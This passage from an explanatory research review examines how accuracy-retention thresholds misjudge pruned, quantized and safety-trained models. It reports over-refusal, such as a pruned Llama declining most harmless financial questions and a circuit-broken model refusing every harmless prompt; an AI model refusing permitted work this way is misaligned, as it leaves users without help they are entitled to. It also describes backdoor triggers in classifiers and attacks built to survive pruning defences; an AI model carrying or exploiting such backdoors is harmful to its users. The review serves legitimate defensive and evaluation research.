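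The margin again helps explain the order, since tasks with small average margins failed earlier in every model. Facts with rare answers also failed before facts with common ones. Fragility under compression also depended on the answer format. The typical fragility of writing out an answer was 1.4 times that of choosing from a list. This ratio rose to 2.1 when the answer had to go into a fixed computer-readable template, and to 6.5 when it had to be written twice, separated by a comma.

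These ratios show how much a 95 percent rule could miss. If a model keeps 95 percent of its above-chance score when choosing from a list, the formula predicts that it keeps about 93 percent when writing the answer, 90 percent in the template and 72 percent when writing the answer twice. Most failures in that last format were formatting errors, and many of the failed responses still contained the right answer. A person might find those responses acceptable, but a program that requires an exact format would not be able to use them.

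A single benchmark can therefore give some warning if it is fragile. Multiple-choice tests are convenient but tend to be the last to show damage. Wang and Bagci also estimated the strength of the damage from four tasks and then predicted accuracy on the other twelve. Their typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every task declined equally. Even the smaller error is far too large to check a limit of one or even five points.

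Under GPTQ, which quantizes the weights, the order held within each model but not across models, where the correlation was only 0.095. It also didn't hold for long answers such as computer code and step-by-step reasoning. The researchers didn't test refusals, so their formula can't predict whether a compressed model will decline harmful requests.

Some published rankings of which abilities are most fragile partly reflect how the tests were scored. Wang and Bagci corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same format in the 13 rankings they could recompute, and the differences between abilities shrank, vanished or reversed in nine of them. Guessing does not explain the gap in the 4-bit Llama model, because the model keeps 99.6 percent of its above-chance score on MMLU. Format may explain part of it, because the model picks an option on MMLU but has to write out a solution on GSM8K and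 MATH-500.

### Refusals after pruning and retraining

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused between 66 and 97 percent of unsafe requests before pruning, and between 29 and 51 percent afterwards.

These models would have failed any ordinary capability threshold. They retained at most 7 percent of their original scores in mathematics and in function calling (writing a correctly formatted instruction for another program). But engineers normally retrain a model after removing layers, and the retrained versions are harder to judge.

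Dhoka and colleagues measured safety as the average of the share of unsafe requests a model refused and the share of harmless requests it answered, so a model that refused everything would score 50 percent. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97 percent of unsafe requests but also 51 percent of harmless ones, scoring 73 percent. The researchers retrained the pruned version on an equal mixture of six kinds of data, including safety examples with answers written by the unpruned model. Over-refusal returned with the safety training, with the model refusing 59 percent of harmless requests after a million tokens and 52 percent after 4.48 million.

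In another run, a program used short trials to choose the mixture, which included no safety examples. The resulting model refused only 6 percent of harmless requests, but also only 50 percent of unsafe ones. Its safety score was 99 percent of the unpruned model's, because the improvement on harmless requests offset the loss on unsafe ones. It would have met a 95 percent retention threshold on this score despite refusing half of the unsafe requests instead of nearly all of them.

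SmolLM2-1.7B showed a similar trade-off. With the equal mixture, it refused 75 percent of unsafe requests and 21 percent of harmless ones. With one of the planned mixtures, it refused 43 percent and 8 percent. The researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases, a method that agreed with human labels on 92 percent of a sample of 240 responses. They did not check whether the answers to unsafe requests were harmful, and some may have been useless, especially before retraining.

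### Refusals after quantization

Quantization usually does less damage than removing layers, but a good quality score is still weak evidence that a quantized model will refuse harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantized versions of six models with at most about seven billion parameters. In nine of them, quality was no more than two points below the baseline, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used the 4-bit methods AWQ or GPTQ.

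The worst cases were two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rates fell by 62 and 68 points. Their quality scores, which measured how closely the answers matched reference texts, rose by more than eight points. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the score was probably a poor measure of quality as well.

Von Rad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with broader tests. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, retained performance had almost no correlation with retained safety (−0.04), though it correlated strongly with truthfulness. One 4-bit Llama model kept 99.78 percent of its knowledge score and 98.03 percent of its safety score, but only 67.51 percent of its fairness score. Seventeen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate correlation with safety. The program that judged responses to jailbreaks also agreed with human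 labels only 61.5 percent of the time, and its errors could hide a real relationship.

There is also good evidence that mild quantization often does no harm to safety. In Kadadekar's study, quantizing to 5, 6 or 8 bits in a format popular on personal computers changed refusal rates by less than three points for every model tested. Von Rad and colleagues found that an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B had 101.9 percent of the original model's safety score. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Hong and colleagues, which found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*: pruning often moved the place in the network where a signal linked to refusal arises, and quantization did not.

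The choice of model can affect refusal rates more than the number of bits. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models at 16 bits refused between 10.2 and 74.9 percent of harmful medical requests, a gap larger than any change caused by quantization. Still, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3 percent at 16 bits to 30.7 percent at 4 bits, a relative drop of nearly 18 percent.

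A compressed model can also score higher on safety because it refuses more requests in general, including harmless ones. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small models 400 jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of them at 16 bits and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. But the 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The other two models showed no significant change on these prompts.

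To find out why the effect varies, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. On average, these hardly changed the models' behaviour. When the real errors were doubled or halved, the shift in behaviour grew or shrank roughly in proportion, which suggests that the pattern of rounding matters. Another common 4-bit format produced no shift in Llama's refusals. Neither the number of bits nor the loss in predictive accuracy indicated which versions would behave differently.

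Kaya recommends comparing every quantized version with its original, and using an 8-bit copy to measure how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. In one test, the 8-bit copies received a different verdict from the originals on 3 to 10 percent of harmful requests, depending on the model, but the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly.

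## Pruning neurons to remove backdoors from classifiers

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes an early pruning rule with a security aim. The method prunes image and speech classifiers to remove backdoors while keeping their other behaviour, and stops when accuracy on ordinary inputs has fallen by a set amount.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network. The attacker typically adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training examples and changes their labels. The network learns to misclassify inputs that contain the trigger and to behave normally on other inputs. Researchers measure clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without the trigger) and attack success (usually the share of triggered inputs that the network classifies as the attacker intended).

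Liu and colleagues reproduced three published attacks. In the first, a face recognizer identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. In the second, a noise pattern made a speech recognizer mistake each spoken digit for the next one. In the third, a sticky note on a traffic sign made a detector mistake the sign for another kind.

In the threat model, a customer pays an outside company to train a network. The customer tests the result on private data and accepts it only if its accuracy meets a threshold, which the contract may specify. An attacker at the company knows this and makes sure that the network performs well on clean inputs. A backdoored network has therefore passed one accuracy threshold before any defence begins.

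### How Fine-Pruning works

The method relies on an earlier finding that backdoors tend to use neurons that are almost inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean data through the network and records each neuron's average output. She then prunes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, measures clean accuracy after each, and stops when it falls below a limit chosen in advance. Finally, she fine-tunes the network by training it a little further on clean data. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, which is the final layer that scans the input for local patterns.

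They describe three phases of pruning. The first neurons removed contribute nothing on either clean or backdoored inputs. The next contribute only to the backdoor, so attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. The last contribute to classifying clean inputs, so removing them reduces accuracy. If the phases come in this order, a fall in accuracy means the backdoor neurons have already been pruned. In the three networks, attack success collapsed once 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons had been pruned.

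An attacker who expects pruning can disrupt this order by making the backdoor share neurons with normal behaviour. When Liu and colleagues tested such an attack on the face recognizer, pruning alone reduced attack success only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23 percent. The method therefore includes fine-tuning on clean data. Clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so this training changes their weights and can overwrite the backdoor.

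### The 4 percent limit

Liu and colleagues report results for a 4 percent limit on the loss of clean accuracy. Pruning without fine-tuning until the loss exceeded this limit reduced attack success from 99 to 0 percent for faces, from 77 to 13 percent for speech and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs. They call the pruned networks "immune", which is hard to reconcile with the 35 percent for traffic signs.

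These results are also the only reason they give for the limit. They cite compression research to show that networks can lose many neurons with little harm, but no source for the 4 percent. They could see that the limit worked because they knew the triggers. As they acknowledge, a real defender doesn't know what the backdoor is, so she can't tell when it stops working.

The table gives the results of the full method, including fine-tuning. The "adapted" attacks are those designed to survive pruning.

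| Task and attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Faces, adapted | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Speech, original | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 2.0% |
| Speech, adapted | 98.8% | 98.6% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, original | 84.9% | 87.3% | 99.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, adapted | 82.0% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 36.6% |

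No network lost more than 0.2 points of accuracy, so all six would pass even MLPerf's 99 percent rule. The traffic sign networks became more accurate, but the sticky note attack still worked about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues note that this attack is harder to stop because any wrong answer counts as a success.

### Why the rule watches clean accuracy

The defender has clean data but no examples of the trigger, so she can measure clean accuracy but not attack success. Any rule for when to stop pruning therefore has to depend on clean accuracy.

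As in compression, the limit on accuracy loss decides how much the network is pruned, but here the defender cannot measure the benefit separately. A strict limit protects accuracy but may end the pruning before it reaches the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found this with a later pruning method in *TARE*, an audit of the drawbacks of backdoor defences. When allowed to lose two points of accuracy, the method cleared the backdoor from only 3 of 14 networks, and attacks still succeeded 51 percent of the time on average.

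### Networks that pass and keep the backdoor

Meeting the accuracy limit is no evidence that the backdoor is gone, because an untreated network would also meet it. Liu and colleagues found results close to this when they fine-tuned networks without pruning them. The speech recognizer kept its 99.0 percent accuracy, but the original attack still succeeded 43.5 percent of the time. The traffic sign detector's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 85.7 percent, but the attack still succeeded 92.1 percent of the time.

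A limit on accuracy loss can even lead to choosing the wrong network. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) tested Fine-Pruning with different amounts of clean data against an attack that blends a faint random pattern into the whole image. Before the defence, the network's accuracy was 94.82 percent and the attack always succeeded.

| Clean images available | Clean accuracy after | Points lost | Attack success after |
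|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.29% | 3.53 | 99.95% |
| 500 | 92.40% | 2.42 | 65.39% |
| 5,000 | 88.26% | 6.56 | 0.38% |

A four-point limit on the finished network's accuracy loss would rule out the only success while allowing both failures. Wu and Wang suspect that a network fine-tuned on only a few images memorizes them and otherwise changes little, which would preserve both its accuracy and its backdoor.

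Fine-Pruning can also fail when the attacker has not tried to evade it. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that the method failed on the same sunglasses backdoor when the network was trained with different settings, such as another learning rate. Clean inputs then activated the backdoor neurons too. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The attack leaves the training labels correct, and the network learns the trigger with neurons that it also needs to classify clean inputs. Pruning until clean accuracy fell by four points, with no fine-tuning, left attack success unchanged in three of the tested cases and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others.

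Researchers who know the trigger can measure the attack success rate directly, but even a very low rate does not prove that the backdoor is gone. According to *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), traces of a backdoor can survive in a network that seems clean, and an adversary may be able to reactivate the backdoor.

### How later defences set the limit

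Wu and Wang's own method, adversarial neuron pruning, has no accuracy limit. It looks for small changes to the neurons' weights that cause as many errors as possible on clean data. Backdoored networks break down more easily under such changes and often give the attacker's answer without any trigger, which suggests that the most sensitive neurons belong to the backdoor. The method then learns a mask m between 0 and 1 for every neuron by minimizing

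α × (error on clean data) + (1 − α) × (error on clean data under the worst small changes).

Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and pruned every neuron whose final mask value was below 0.2. With 500 clean images, this lowered accuracy by an average of 1.47 points across six attacks. Attack success fell below 1 percent for five of the attacks and to 4 percent for the sixth.

They chose the cut-off of 0.2 from curves for four network designs, all of which had high accuracy and low attack success at cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.5. Drawing those curves requires a known trigger. For a defender facing an unknown attack, they suggest tuning the method on a known one and reusing the settings, which worked for the one pair of attacks they describe. This is better than watching accuracy alone, because the defender sees the known backdoor disappear, but it assumes that the unknown backdoor resembles the known one.

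In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) pruned attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, from a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They stopped when validation accuracy fell below 85 percent, a limit they openly borrowed from an earlier backdoor defence called PURE, not from compression. They also call this limit optimal because lowering it from 95 to 85 percent reduced the effect of the trigger with little loss of accuracy, but this comparison again requires knowing the trigger.

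With their best method against triggers based on sentence structure, the classifier reached 91.6 percent accuracy on clean reviews after pruning and fine-tuning. But it still labelled 31.7 percent of triggered negative reviews as positive, compared with 41.7 percent after fine-tuning alone. The trigger probably didn't cause all of the remaining errors, since the classifier also mislabels about 8 percent of clean reviews.

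*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) stops pruning when clean accuracy drops by more than 5 percent, on the grounds that heavier pruning would make the model unusable. That is a sensible reason to limit accuracy loss, but it doesn't show whether pruning within that limit is enough to remove a backdoor.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that, as in these cases, researchers had mostly chosen their settings by experiment, without a clear strategy for an unknown attack.

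### What the defence costs a network with no backdoor

A defender usually doesn't know whether her network has a backdoor. If the probability that it does is p, the expected loss of accuracy from pruning is (1 − p) times the loss on a clean network plus p times the loss on a backdoored one. When backdoors are rare, the loss on clean networks matters most, but papers usually report only the loss on backdoored networks.

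Xu and colleagues measured both. For each backdoored network, they trained a second network the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor, and applied the same defence to it. One of the defences was adversarial neuron pruning as implemented in BackdoorBench, a widely used software benchmark. That version tries a series of cut-offs and, among those that reduce accuracy by less than 10 percent of its original value, picks the one with the lowest attack success on the test set. A real defender could not make this selection.

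Xu and colleagues compared this with a rule that a defender could follow in practice, pruning as much as the same 10 percent limit allows. On a simple patch-trigger attack, both rules removed the backdoor from all 11 networks, but the average loss on the twins rose from 2.49 points with the original rule to 6.44 with the practical one. Because a twin has no backdoor, the original rule responds to random variation in attack success and often prunes very little, while the practical rule keeps pruning until it reaches the limit.

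The measured loss also depends on the baseline model. Xu and colleagues found that, for three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, a configuration error kept the learning rate, the size of each training step, from ever decreasing. The resulting networks were undertrained, so the fine-tuning in a defence improved them whether or not they had a backdoor. With the settings for one of these attacks, Fine-Pruning appeared to raise the twins' accuracy by 1.68 points, but after the researchers corrected the error, it lowered accuracy by 0.86 points. An undertrained baseline makes any accuracy limit easier to meet. Extra training may also explain why the traffic sign networks of Liu and colleagues improved.

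### Single points and whole curves

Researchers can avoid choosing a single limit on accuracy loss by plotting clean accuracy and attack success at every level of pruning. Liu and colleagues plotted such curves in 2018, and some later papers do the same. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) varies the pruning setting for Fine-Pruning from 10 to 90 percent and finds no workable compromise. In three detectors, attack success fell below half only at settings above 50 to 70 percent, where the detectors were failing in general. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) likewise finds that accuracy and attack success both stay high over a wide range of pruning levels and then drop together. These curves show that a looser limit would not have helped, while a single result at a 4 percent limit would show only that the backdoor had survived.

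Large comparisons still tend to reduce each defence to one point. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, cover 11,492 combinations of attack and defence. Their overview plots one pair of values for each combination, and they also merge the two into a single score:

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2,

where a negative fall counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Fine-Pruning's result on the original traffic sign attack would score 0.85, because attack success fell by 70 points and accuracy did not fall. A defence that eliminated the backdoor but cost 30 points of accuracy would also score 0.85, although the first network is still open to attack and the second may be useless.

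Many papers give too little information for even this comparison. Abad and colleagues found clean accuracy figures for only about 48 percent of the defences at AI conferences and 39 percent of those at security conferences. Some of those papers aim only to detect backdoors, and other measures may suit that goal better. Abad and colleagues also recommend that researchers report clean accuracy after applying a defence to a network with no backdoor, which most of the papers did not discuss.

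## How the choice of helpfulness benchmark changes the verdict

An altered model can nearly meet a tolerance threshold on one test of usefulness and miss it badly on another. After Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reduce harmful responses, its accuracy on trivia questions fell by about 6 percent, but the share of harmless financial questions it answered at length fell by 86 percent.

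### One pruned model on several tests

The table below uses results from the first version of the paper. The researchers used TriviaQA to choose how much to prune. The "zero-shot" average covers six short multiple-choice tests of reading and common sense, given without worked examples. For the financial questions, the researchers generated harmless requests from a few hand-picked ones and counted long answers, apologies and refusals. "Limit met" is the strictest retention threshold (99, 95 or 90 percent) that the pruned model meets.

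| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Retention | Limit met | Qwen2.5-14B | Retention | Limit met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.68 to 0.64 | 94.1% | 90% | 0.69 to 0.65 | 94.2% | 90% |
| Zero-shot average | 0.63 to 0.58 | 92.1% | 90% | 0.66 to 0.62 | 93.9% | 90% |
| Perplexity (old ÷ new) | 6.8 to 7.1 | 95.8% | 95% | 5.2 to 5.6 | 92.9% | 90% |
| Financial questions answered at length | 86.4% to 12.1% | 14.0% | None | 98.7% to 93.3% | 94.5% | 90% |
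| Financial questions not refused | 97.7% to 29.9% | 30.6% | None | 100% to 98.6% | 98.6% | 95% |

No result meets the 99 percent limit, and some of the other verdicts depend on rounding or on how retention is calculated. The paper rounds accuracy to two decimal places, so Llama's retention on TriviaQA could be anywhere from 92.7 to 95.6 percent, and may or may not meet the 95 percent limit. Perplexity has no natural retention score. Dividing the old perplexity by the new one gives 92.9 percent for Qwen, which misses the 95 percent limit. Dividing their logarithms, which measure the error that training minimizes, gives 95.7 percent, which meets it.

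Correcting for guessing changes the zero-shot verdict. Three of the six tests offer two options and the others usually offer four, so a model that guessed would score about 0.375. Llama's margin above that level fell from 0.255 to 0.205, so it kept only 80 percent of it.

The two models in the table have almost the same retention on TriviaQA, yet Llama mostly stopped answering financial questions while Qwen mostly kept answering them. Qwen did apologize first in 73.0 percent of its responses. The larger Qwen2.5-32B apologized in 45.9 percent, refused 0.5 percent and answered 89.7 percent at length, down from 98.8. Neither Qwen model had apologized before pruning. Both would pass at a 90 percent threshold if an apology followed by an answer counts as a success, but would fail if the evaluator also wants the original manner preserved.

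In the revised paper, with its wider suite of tests, Orgad and colleagues conclude that usefulness "remains largely intact". When they looked into the drop in instruction following, they found that the model had become more cautious and tended to over-refuse. The wider suite therefore showed signs of the problem, but the financial questions remain the clearest evidence of its size.

### What each kind of test can detect

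On many multiple-choice benchmarks, the model assigns a probability to each option, and the evaluation software takes the most probable one as its answer. The model writes nothing, so it cannot refuse. A large drop in score suggests damaged knowledge or language ability, but a model that refused every question in conversation could still score well.

TriviaQA requires a written answer, and Orgad and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere. A refusal would therefore count as a mistake, while an apology followed by the right answer would count as correct. But few trivia questions sound dangerous enough for a model to refuse them.

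Mathematics and programming problems require a long series of correct steps, and one error can spoil the result. This makes them more sensitive to general damage, as von Rad and colleagues' tests of a 4-bit Llama model showed. However, they are no closer than trivia to the subjects that a safety intervention targets.

Instruction-following tests are more likely to detect a change in a model's manner. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format, and an unrequested apology can make a response fail. It reports a strict score and a loose score, which allows for additions such as an introductory line. If only the strict score falls, the model has probably started adding a preamble. If both fall, it may have lost some ability to follow instructions or started refusing.

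For open-ended requests, researchers often ask another language model to rate the responses. Orgad and colleagues did this with 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. Such ratings cover more of what people want from a chatbot, but they depend on the judge model's criteria for a good response. The researchers also used ordinary examples from Alpaca to decide which weights to spare, so this test may favour the pruned models.

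Over-refusal sets consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 of them, including a question about how to kill a process on a computer, and 200 unsafe prompts so that a model can't do well just by answering everything. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts written by language models. Even these sets can miss a loss of helpfulness on a particular topic. Many of XSTest's harmless prompts involve double meanings, figures of speech, fiction or history, so a model that handles them well could still refuse to discuss investments.

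### Why tests on unrelated subjects understate the loss

A targeted intervention is supposed to leave unrelated behaviour alone, so it should do best on tests of that behaviour. The examples that Orgad and colleagues used to protect ordinary abilities contained no safety-related prompts, and nothing else in the procedure specifically protected harmless requests on sensitive subjects. They chose to test financial advice because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those for insider trading strategies, and the pruning seemed likely to affect legitimate questions too.

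A broad test may include a few sensitive questions, but averaging hides what happens to them. Suppose that a share f of a model's original score comes from sensitive questions, and that an intervention removes a share L of that part and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall loss is f × L. For Llama's long answers to financial questions, L is 0.86. If the sensitive questions behaved in the same way, the whole test would show:

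- at least 99 percent retention if f is below about 1.2 percent
- at least 95 percent retention if f is below about 5.8 percent
- at least 90 percent retention if f is below about 11.6 percent

If 10 of a test's 1,000 questions were of this kind, the model would still pass a 99 percent rule after losing most of its ability or willingness to answer them.

The choice of test also affects the paper's main scientific claim, that the weights behind harmful responses are largely separable from those behind useful ones. The supporting curves plot harmfulness against TriviaQA accuracy. If financial advice were the measure of usefulness instead, the two sets of weights would look much less separable in the pruned Llama model, although they might look about as separable as before in the Qwen models.

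### Chat quality and over-refusal

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making Mistral-7B-Instruct safer and reports both chat quality and over-refusal for the same altered models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. Circuit breaking trains it to produce random output in reply to harmful requests. Goal prioritization changes no weights and adds a long prompt telling the model to put safety first. The paper's own method prunes weights that contribute more to unsafe responses than to safe ones, either all at once or in steps guided by a search.

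They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, in which another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. They measured over-refusal with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench. The table shows both results as retention.

| Method | Unsafe responses | MT-Bench score | Retention | Harmless prompts not refused | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.8% | 8.07 | | 77.3% | |
| DPO | 17.0% | 7.95 | 98.5% | 76.3% | 98.7% |
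| Circuit breaking | 0% | 8.16 | 101.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal prioritization | 0% | 7.33 | 90.8% | 40.3% | 52.1% |
| Pruning all at once | 11.2% | 2.70 | 33.5% | 63.7% | 82.4% |
| Pruning in steps | 1.17% | 7.13 | 88.4% | 54.0% | 69.9% |

The DPO model refused 23.7 percent of the harmless prompts, only one point more than the baseline model's 22.7 percent. Its loss on MT-Bench was also small, so it would meet a 95 percent limit on both tests, but it did the least for safety.

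The benchmark results differ most for circuit breaking. The circuit-broken model ranked first on MT-Bench, slightly above the unaltered model, but refused every harmless prompt in the over-refusal test. Some of these "refusals" may have been the random text that the method is meant to produce. Either way, the responses were of little use, with an average rating of 2.83, compared with 7.71 for the baseline. The result may be specific to this version of the model, because circuit breaking left two larger Mistral models about as unsafe as before and did not increase their over-refusal.

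Pruning all at once had the opposite effect. The model still responded to most of the harmless prompts, but its responses received poor ratings of 2.97 on those prompts and 2.70 on MT-Bench. An over-refusal test doesn't count nonsense as a refusal, so a broken model can look helpful if researchers don't also report the quality of its responses.

A model's quality ratings can hold steady or rise even when it refuses more of the prompts being rated. The model pruned in steps refused 46.0 percent of the harmless prompts, twice as many as the baseline, but its average rating on them was almost unchanged at 7.73. With goal prioritization, the model refused 59.7 percent and its rating rose to 8.04. The judge may approve of polite refusals, since it gave goal prioritization 9.95 out of 10 for its replies to harmful requests.

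Another explanation is that the count of refusals is too high. Si and colleagues list phrases they treat as signs of refusal, including "illegal" and "As an". If they used this list for the harmless prompts, they would have counted some full answers as refusals because those answers contained a warning. Having people read a sample of the responses would help settle which explanation is right.

The way Si and colleagues selected the final model may have contributed to its over-refusal. They compared pruned versions on their rate of unsafe responses and their judged quality in ordinary conversations, so they did not directly penalize a model for refusing harmless requests that sounded suspicious. They call the loss of general performance negligible, but the pruned model kept 88.4 percent of the original's MT-Bench score, which would fail even a 90 percent limit.

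The two costs also varied separately when they pruned other models:

| Model | Retention of judged quality | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 94.2% | 40.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 88.2% | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 82.8% | 43.0% | 24.3% |

The Llama variant lost the most quality but refused far fewer harmless prompts than before. Meeting a limit on one measure would be weak evidence of performance on the other.

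### Reasoning scores after safety training

Safety training can also reduce scores on problems unrelated to harm. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. In one version, the examples contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. The other version used SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning about harmful requests.

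| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After direct refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

Direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut the average reasoning score to 51.2 percent of the reasoning model's. SafeChain retained 88.8 percent on average, but retention varied by test, with 95.4 percent on MATH-500, 87.9 percent on GPQA and 75 percent on AIME. A paper that reported only MATH-500 could therefore say that the model met a 95 percent retention threshold. The AIME result is weak evidence of a larger loss, though, because the difference is three problems out of 30.

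The baseline matters at least as much as the benchmark. Huang and colleagues measure the tax relative to the reasoning model, which is the right choice for a developer deciding whether to add safety training to it. The SafeChain version retains 138 percent of the reasoning performance of the model before reasoning training, so the full sequence of training improved reasoning. It also raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7 to 30.8 percent.

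Huang and colleagues report only GPQA scores for two other reasoning models. A version of DeepSeek-R1 kept 98.2 percent of its score after training on SafeChain, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The researchers suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain's examples came from a larger model in the same family. LIMO-32B kept 83.7 percent of its score, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

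Neither of the study's measures covers over-refusal, which may account for some of the drop in "harmful" answers. For example, one test question asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and many users would expect a chatbot to answer it.

Later methods have reduced the tax, though the reported gains are hard to compare. By the scores in the table above, a model trained on direct refusals would have to improve by 95 percent to regain its original score, far more than the 30.2 percent gain in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples while researchers steer it towards refusal, and reports favourable trade-offs on two families of reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier remedies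 reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, say that their method effectively eliminates the tax. At each training step, it calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

s − (s·r ÷ r·r) × r.

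This removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning, so for small steps the remaining change should not reduce the reasoning score. But the researchers calculate r from mathematics, programming and other questions with checkable answers, so the mathematical guarantee covers only the abilities those questions represent. They also train on other harmless requests, and report that models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters keep their reasoning ability and over-refuse less.

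### Separating refusal from lost ability

A model can score lower because it no longer knows the answers or because it declines to give them. If a model refuses a share q of the questions and correctly answers a share a of the rest, its score is (1 − q) × a. Suppose a baseline model refuses nothing and scores 80 percent, and the altered version scores 72 percent. The altered model may have refused a tenth of the questions and answered the rest as well as before, or it may have answered them all and made more mistakes. In both cases it retains 90 percent of the baseline score.

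Reporting q and a separately is a simple improvement, although a model that refuses mainly the hard questions will seem more accurate on the rest. Orgad and colleagues used a more direct method on two tasks, identifying whether a request was harmful and explaining why it was. They recorded how often the models refused, then supplied the opening words of an answer and let the models continue, which usually prevents a refusal. The table uses figures from the revised paper, with accuracy averaged over harmful and harmless requests.

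| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen-14B before | Qwen-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to say whether a request was harmful | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Accuracy with opening words supplied | 98.5% | 84% | 99.5% | 89% |
| Refused to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Rating of explanation (1 to 5) with opening words supplied | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The pruned Qwen model retained 89 percent of its accuracy at recognizing harmful requests when it was given the supplied words. Without them, it would seem to have lost almost all of this ability, mostly because it refused to answer.

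The pruned Llama model classified 32 percent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 percent, even when it could not easily refuse. Its retention on this task was 85 percent, so both models would fail a 90 percent limit. Orgad and colleagues describe recognition and explanation as largely preserved. That is reasonable by comparison with the ability to write harmful responses, which the researchers set out to remove, but the results would not meet most numerical thresholds.

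The same experiment was not reported for the financial questions. Llama's trivia score suggests that it still knew much of what it needed to answer them. A person who wants advice gets none whether the model refuses or lacks the knowledge, but the difference matters to a developer who wants to repair the model. Excess refusals may disappear after a little training on harmless examples, whereas lost knowledge has to be taught again.

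The reasoning losses in *Safety Tax* are similarly ambiguous. A model trained on short, fixed reasoning may have kept most of its mathematical ability but learned to stop thinking too soon. Brevity may not fully explain the losses, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. Measuring answer length and how often the model refused mathematics problems would narrow the possible explanations.

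### The case for broad averages

Broad averages are still useful. Other researchers can run the same public tests on their own models, which makes results easier to compare than those in the pruning papers that Blalock and colleagues reviewed. Averages over thousands of questions also have less random error than scores on a small specialized test, and they reveal general damage. A model as badly impaired as the Mistral model pruned all at once would do poorly on almost any of them.

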